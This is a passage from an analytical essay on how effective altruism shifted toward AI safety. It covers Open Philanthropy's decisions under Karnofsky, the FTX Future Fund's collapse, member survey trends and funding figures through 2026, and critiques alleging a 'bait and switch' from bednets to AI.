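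He considered these risks neglected because only a few groups focused on them, most with ties to effective altruism, and mainstream AI researchers had little incentive to join in. His biggest reservation had long been tractability, since transformative AI might be more than a century away and preparing for it so early could easily be futile. By 2016 he had come to think that some technical problems were worth working on immediately, and that even projects that failed would help a field grow. At first he committed mainly senior staff time, because he saw few grants that were ready to make.

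Ten years later, halfway through the forecast period, Karnofsky's estimate of "at least 10%" looks cautious, although a single outcome cannot prove it right or wrong. AI has not yet transformed the world on the scale he had in mind, but it can carry out long programming and research tasks with little help, and 80,000 Hours regards the arrival of AGI by 2035 as a serious possibility. The opposite view, for which Karnofsky quoted the prominent researcher Andrew Ng, has held up much worse. Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and thought such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

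Karnofsky had based his estimate mostly on long discussions with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He had not relied on surveys, which he thought recorded off-the-cuff guesses. He acknowledged the risk of an echo chamber and sought out sceptics. Of the 35 researchers he asked for a conversation, 25 had agreed by then, and fewer of them were strong sceptics than he expected. But a few prominent people he thought might be highly sceptical had declined.

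The funder's most controversial grant involved the same ties. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted a voice at OpenAI because it thought that, if transformative AI came early, OpenAI might have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on safety. In the same document, it disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

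Hoffman criticised the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. By his count, it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and he argued that it mainly gave OpenAI an endorsement. It is hard to establish whether the board seat made AI safer, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without it. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy also awarded $3.75 million to MIRI, which Karnofsky had advised donors against five years earlier.

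### Why global health kept its funding

In *Worldview Diversification* (December 2016), Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy would not drop its other causes despite these beliefs. By "worldview" he meant a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving, such as that chickens matter morally or that most of our impact lies in the far future. **Worldview diversification** means putting substantial money behind each worldview that seems plausible.

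He began with the strongest argument against it. GiveWell estimated that bednets saved a year of human life for about $100. Cage-free campaigns could spare 200 hens from cages for a dollar, and if each hen then had two years of life that was 25% better, every cent provided the equivalent of one year of hen life. Someone who values human and hen life equally should therefore think the campaigns 10,000 times as good as bednets, while someone who gives hens no moral weight should think them worthless. Few views in between make the two causes about equally good, so it seems that a donor should give everything to the one more likely to be better.

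Karnofsky's main answer was diminishing returns. He guessed that in a small field such as AI safety, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums and ten plausible worldviews. In nine of them, one sum does 1 unit of good, and in the tenth it does 5. Putting all the money into the tenth does 10 units of good, but spreading it evenly does 14. Putting it all into the tenth would do more good only if one sum there did more than nine times as much good as one sum in any of the others.

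Longtermist estimates easily exceed that mark. On Greaves and MacAskill's main figures, AI safety is 40 trillion times as good as bednets, and Karnofsky agreed that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. The argument therefore works only for someone who doesn't take such figures at face value. Karnofsky didn't, partly because he knew thoughtful people who understood the case for each worldview and still rejected it.

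Another of Karnofsky's arguments needs no common measure of good. He imagines people with different values who must agree on how to use money before they know which of them will be rich. They might well agree that whoever gets most of it should give some to each of the others' causes. On his figures, the rich person would lose about half of what they could achieve by spending everything on their own cause, and the others would gain far more than they could have managed alone.

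*Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (January 2018) proposed dividing the organization's money into separate pots, each with its own standard for judging grants. Karnofsky, who wrote it, expected at least half of the money to go to longtermist work and about 10% to "straightforward charity", which for the time being meant GiveWell's recommendations. This protected global health funding, because bednets would no longer have to beat AI safety by longtermist standards. AI safety work also wouldn't have to meet GiveWell's standard of evidence.

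In June 2021 Open Philanthropy extended this division to its leadership. It made Alexander Berger co-chief executive, in charge of global health, farm animal welfare and scientific research among other causes, while Karnofsky kept AI, pandemics and efforts to recruit people to protect the long-run future. Karnofsky later gave up the post to work only on AI, and Berger became sole chief executive. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and now works at Anthropic, the AI company that Dario and Daniela Amodei co-founded.

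### A few people, and one more donor

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), Karnofsky called his own conversion "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund work on AI risk and effective altruism, and he thought it right that individual leaders' views should carry such weight. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had the final say on how to divide the money. The arguments had hardly changed since Bostrom's 2003 paper, and Karnofsky had known of them since 2007, but large sums moved only after he was persuaded.

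Karnofsky was not solely responsible for the shift. 80,000 Hours had put catastrophic risks above global health while he was still undecided about AI, and a widely read book and the public reaction to it helped persuade him. But the two organisations did not reach their views independently. 80,000 Hours had drawn up its 2014 list partly from GiveWell's research and in discussion with colleagues who were in touch with Bostrom's institute. The arguments seem to account for the direction of the shift, and a small circle of friends and two donors seem to have largely determined how fast the money followed.

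Beckstead's career shows how small that circle was. He went from Bostrom's institute to Open Philanthropy, where he led grantmaking to grow effective altruism and investigated the 2017 grant to MIRI. He was also one of Karnofsky's housemates. Karnofsky said some of his exposure to the community's ideas came through Beckstead, but he considered his social circle a minor influence.

In February 2022 Beckstead became head of the FTX Future Fund, which FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had set up to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps up to $1 billion. By the summer it had committed more than $130 million to work on AI, pandemics and other longtermist causes. In September it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its views on the risks and timing of advanced AI.

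FTX ran out of money in November, after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. Beckstead and his team resigned on 10 November, along with MacAskill, an adviser to the fund. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Some grantees had already hired staff or left jobs, expecting money that never came. Longtermist organisations, which had briefly had two very large funders, again depended mainly on Open Philanthropy.

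## How far members and money moved, and whether effective altruism is now only AI safety

In September 2026 the Trump administration attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Insiders had already made a milder version of this complaint. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a retreat where the writer expected hard questions about which interventions are most effective. Instead, someone asked whether any charities work, and nearly all the other sessions were about technical AI safety or AI policy. The post calls 80,000 Hours' 2025 decision to focus on AGI the clearest sign of the trend.

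One retreat isn't enough evidence to judge the complaint that effective altruism is now only AI safety. The complaint may be about what members believe, where the money goes, or whether leaders were honest about their plans, and the evidence is different for each.

### Two camps with awkward names

Effective altruists often divide themselves into longtermists and **neartermists**, who give priority to people and animals alive now or soon. Some people called neartermists dispute the label, and animal welfare fits neither camp well. Both words describe a person's reasons, but in practice people apply them to causes. Someone who works on AI safety or nuclear war because it could kill people alive today usually counts as a longtermist, while a donor who funds economic growth in poor countries, hoping the gains will compound for centuries, counts as a neartermist.

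The researchers who run the movement's regular survey grouped causes partly because people who rate one of them highly tend to rate the others highly too, whatever their motives. In 2022 they asked whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, which is close to the definition of strong longtermism. Of those who answered, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed. The correlation between agreement and a preference for longtermist causes was 0.46, so belief in strong longtermism accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in that preference. Attitudes to risk and evidence probably explain some of the rest.

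### What members say

In the first survey, in 2014, 813 respondents considered themselves members of the movement. Asked which causes they supported, 71% chose global poverty and 54% chose at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk", according to the EA Forum. Most members therefore already had some sympathy for long-term causes, but because they could choose several, their answers don't show which cause they would put first.

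Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* asked people to choose among global poverty, animal welfare, "meta" work such as building the movement, the long-term future (including catastrophic and existential risks) and "other". The long-term future was the most popular choice, at 41%. When the same survey asked people to rate specific causes, global poverty came first, with 62% calling it a top or near-top priority. The two results are compatible because longtermists split their support among AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other risks. The long-term future option also attracted some people who may not have been longtermists, as 46% of those who had called climate change a top priority chose it.

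In the same survey, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered said they now put a different cause first than when they joined. Among those who had switched, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved to the long-term future. This is the most direct evidence that many individuals changed their minds, and that the shift did not come only from new recruits with different interests. The movement was mostly in one direction. Of those who chose global poverty in 2019, 16% had switched from another cause, compared with 55% of those who chose the long-term future.

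In 2022 about 3,000 people rated each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. Researchers then checked which causes each person had rated highest:

| Causes given the highest rating | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Only longtermist ones | 47% | 26% |
| Only neartermist ones | 13% | 31% |

The rest gave their highest rating to both kinds of cause or to neither. The gap among the highly engaged is large, but the method may exaggerate it a little because the researchers classed five causes as longtermist and only three as neartermist. This gave people more chances to rate a longtermist cause highest.

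The measure of engagement may also favour longtermists. Its highest level is for people heavily involved in the community, such as local group leaders or employees of effective altruist organisations. A doctor who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities but takes little part in the community could easily score lower. But the pattern doesn't depend entirely on that definition, because people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge also leaned towards longtermist causes.

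By 2024 AI risk had caught up with global health at the top of the ratings, with about 70% of respondents calling each a top or near-top priority. When that year's survey asked how the movement should divide its resources, respondents on average gave about 37% to near-term work for humans, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term work for animals. Highly engaged respondents gave 39% to longtermist causes, of which AI safety is only one, and 30% to near-term work for humans. In a smaller survey the previous winter, respondents gave AI 23%.

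The 71% from 2014 is a share of people, while the 37% from 2024 is a share of an imaginary budget, so the two figures don't show that support for global poverty halved. The 2024 categories also don't match those of 2022. The best comparison over time comes from the five-point ratings, whose wording has barely changed since 2015. Global poverty was then rated clearly ahead of every other cause. Ratings of AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily since.

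Even these ratings partly reflect who answers the survey. Respondents are volunteers, and the share who were highly engaged rose from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022. Highly engaged people rate AI higher, so that change alone would have raised its average rating. But AI's rating also rose among less engaged respondents, so the change can't be the whole explanation. Nobody can correct for people who left the movement in disappointment, since they no longer take the survey.

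### Where the money went

Members' opinions don't determine where the movement's money goes. In *Historical EA funding data* (2022), Tyler Maule added up the public records of the movement's main funders and found $2.6 billion in grants since 2012. About 63% of it, or $1.6 billion, went to global health, the movement's original cause, even though many leaders turned to the long-term future during that decade.

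However, the decade's total doesn't show the change over time. Open Philanthropy made its first longtermist grant in 2015. In 2022, when the FTX Future Fund was briefly active, longtermism and existential risk received 34.3% of that year's funding, according to the EA Forum. The total also depends on what is counted. Maule left out about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's grants because they went to areas such as criminal justice reform. 80,000 Hours seems to have counted all of them and added guesses for donors who publish nothing.

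AI funding has since grown very fast. Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for 2025 and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying mainly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years and because organisations need time to grow before an expected wave of new donors appears.

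Global health is growing as well. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that its research staff grew from 38 to 79 in two years. GiveWell has also lowered the cost-effectiveness it requires of a programme from eight times its benchmark to six times, which may allow about $90 million in extra grants this year.

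| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety (Coefficient Giving) | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity (Coefficient Giving) | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
| GiveWell's grants (all donors) | $418 million | near or above $1 billion expected |

The two $1 billion figures are not directly comparable. The AI figure is what one funder expects to commit in one year. The commitment to GiveWell has no stated end date, and GiveWell's own total includes money from many other donors.

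On these figures, AI safety commitments will roughly triple in a year while GiveWell's grants will more than double, so AI's share would rise without any cut to global health. A family that needs a bednet is better off when GiveWell has more money, whatever its share of the total. But a member who believes that global health does the most good can still object that the money for AI safety could have bought more bednets.

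Jacobin's critique *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), which draws on public databases, found about $840 million in grants from Coefficient Giving for 2025. Nearly $490 million of this, or 58%, went to "long-term and existential risk", and about $150 million went to global health. But Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a higher total for that year, over $1 billion. The organisation's $351 million for AI safety would be about a third of that, or roughly two-fifths with biosecurity included.

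The discrepancy probably has several causes. Coefficient Giving publishes some grants late and others never. It can count a multi-year grant when it commits the money, while the database entry may appear months later. Database compilers also have to avoid double-counting grants that Coefficient Giving makes through GiveWell, and listing them only under GiveWell understates Coefficient Giving's spending on health. Categories differ even within the organisation. The chief executive's letter gives $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025, less than half of the $351 million, because the smaller figure covers only one team.

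Because of these gaps, *Historical EA funding data* (2025), an update of Maule's work, first concluded that the movement's grants had been falling since 2022 and that AI was drawing money away from global health. Readers then pointed out missing donors, and one suggested that the database might lack half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. With better figures, the author withdrew the claim of an overall decline and found that GiveWell's funding was steady while other funding grew.

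### The charge of bait and switch

Some people who joined to fight poverty came to feel that the movement had lured them in with bednets to recruit them for AI. Gleiberman (2023), a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, made this charge most fully in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*. She drew on 4,836 documents, many of them forum posts and organisations' web pages, to argue that effective altruism had always had two versions, a public one about poverty and one for committed members about AI and existential risk.

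In her account, vague phrases such as "doing good" let both versions of effective altruism share one name. Newcomers took impartiality to mean caring about people in distant countries, while the core applied it to people in the distant future. Because the vocabulary stayed the same, each step from bednets to AI looked small. The Centre for Effective Altruism drew its recruitment as a funnel, with a large audience at the top and a few deeply committed people at the bottom.

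Gleiberman's best evidence is what members wrote to one another. In 2011, a leader of Giving What We Can wrote under a pseudonym on the Felicifia forum that the group that became 80,000 Hours should "talk about lives saved with their public face" and let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in 2015 that existential risk "cannot be the public face of EA". Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy to find that the movement's core members cared most about the far future, but he was uneasy about the gap between what they thought and what they told outsiders, which reminded him a little of "a conspiracy or a church".

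One could reply that none of this was secret. 80,000 Hours published its 2014 ranking with the scores, and Muehlhauser listed the far future among the movement's focus areas in 2013. Cause neutrality also implied that the favoured cause might change. Gleiberman quotes one member who was drawn in by GiveWell's charities, took years to accept longtermism and "never felt duped".

This reply answers the accusation of secrecy better than the accusation of misleading emphasis. A person who took the pledge after watching a talk about malaria had little reason to look up a careers organisation's scoring table. Singer did discuss existential risk in the last chapter of his 2015 book for general readers, but he told them "never mind" if such discussions led in strange directions. Writers who privately thought AI more important, and wrote about bednets because bednets were popular, gave readers a false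 idea of their priorities even if every sentence was true. Gleiberman shows that some people recommended this, but a collection of selected quotations can't show how common it was.

Gleiberman goes too far in claiming that the founders and core leaders put AI first from the beginning and saw poverty merely as a first step in converting recruits. Karnofsky advised donors against the leading AI risk group in 2012 and changed his mind only years later. Global health also received $1.6 billion in ten years, a large sum for a cause meant only to attract recruits. Gleiberman does not doubt that people in the movement sincerely believe they are doing good.

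MacAskill wrote approvingly in 2012 that newcomers tend to begin with poverty or animals and are then often persuaded by the arguments about existential risk. Gleiberman takes the remark as evidence of an early agenda, but it also matches what many members reported in the 2019 survey. By 2019 a guide for local groups warned that people who heard only about the less controversial causes might later feel misled.

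### The dispute in 2026

Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin that AI safety fails the movement's own tests. He thinks it isn't tractable, because nobody has a robust technical plan for safe AI, and isn't neglected, because Anthropic has just opened its public share offering at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. He adds that much safety research makes AI more capable. In his view, the money mainly supports a small, privileged community through conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

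The point about neglect is the weakest of these. Anthropic's valuation reflects what investors expect to earn from AI, but neglect depends on how much people spend on making AI safe. Tractability is harder to judge. Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter says that better models had made safety experiments easier to run, which is a reason to fund more of them but doesn't guarantee that they will solve the problem.

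The charge of insularity has some merit. Salaries alone are weak evidence for it, since any research grant pays researchers, but the funder and its grantees are unusually close. In the same letter, chief executive Alexander Berger discloses that his wife now works for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient Giving has funded since 2019.

Williams (2026) raises almost the opposite worry in the magazine *AI Frontiers*. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead instead. On this view, effective altruists are badly placed to resist AI, however much they care about its dangers. Karnofsky's job at Anthropic is one example of these ties. Money may strengthen them, since Coefficient Giving expects the AI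 boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy, and some of the people who pay for AI safety work in the next few years will probably owe their fortunes to AI.

In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) defends the movement by citing the roughly 340,000 lives that GiveWell estimates it has saved, bans on the pesticides most often used in suicides, and the final trial of a cheap malaria vaccine. In Olvera's experience, people who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity are a loud minority even within AI safety, where most people work on narrower problems such as cybersecurity and export controls.

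This list is good evidence that effective altruism has not always been only about AI, but past achievements don't show where future money will go. Olvera also argues that AI safety is becoming a separate movement, with its own training programmes and many recruits who have no interest in effective altruism. If so, the growth of AI safety is weaker evidence that effective altruists themselves have changed. But the two movements are not fully separate while both depend on Coefficient Giving for much of their money.

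In his 2025 essay on the age of AGI, MacAskill wanted effective altruists to take on problems of the transition to AGI that AI safety has mostly neglected, such as the use of AI to seize political power and the treatment of AI systems that might be conscious. He didn't want them to leave AI to a separate movement and return to their older causes. His proposal would make the movement broader than AI safety, but most of its new causes would still be about AI, which might not reassure members who joined to fund bednets.
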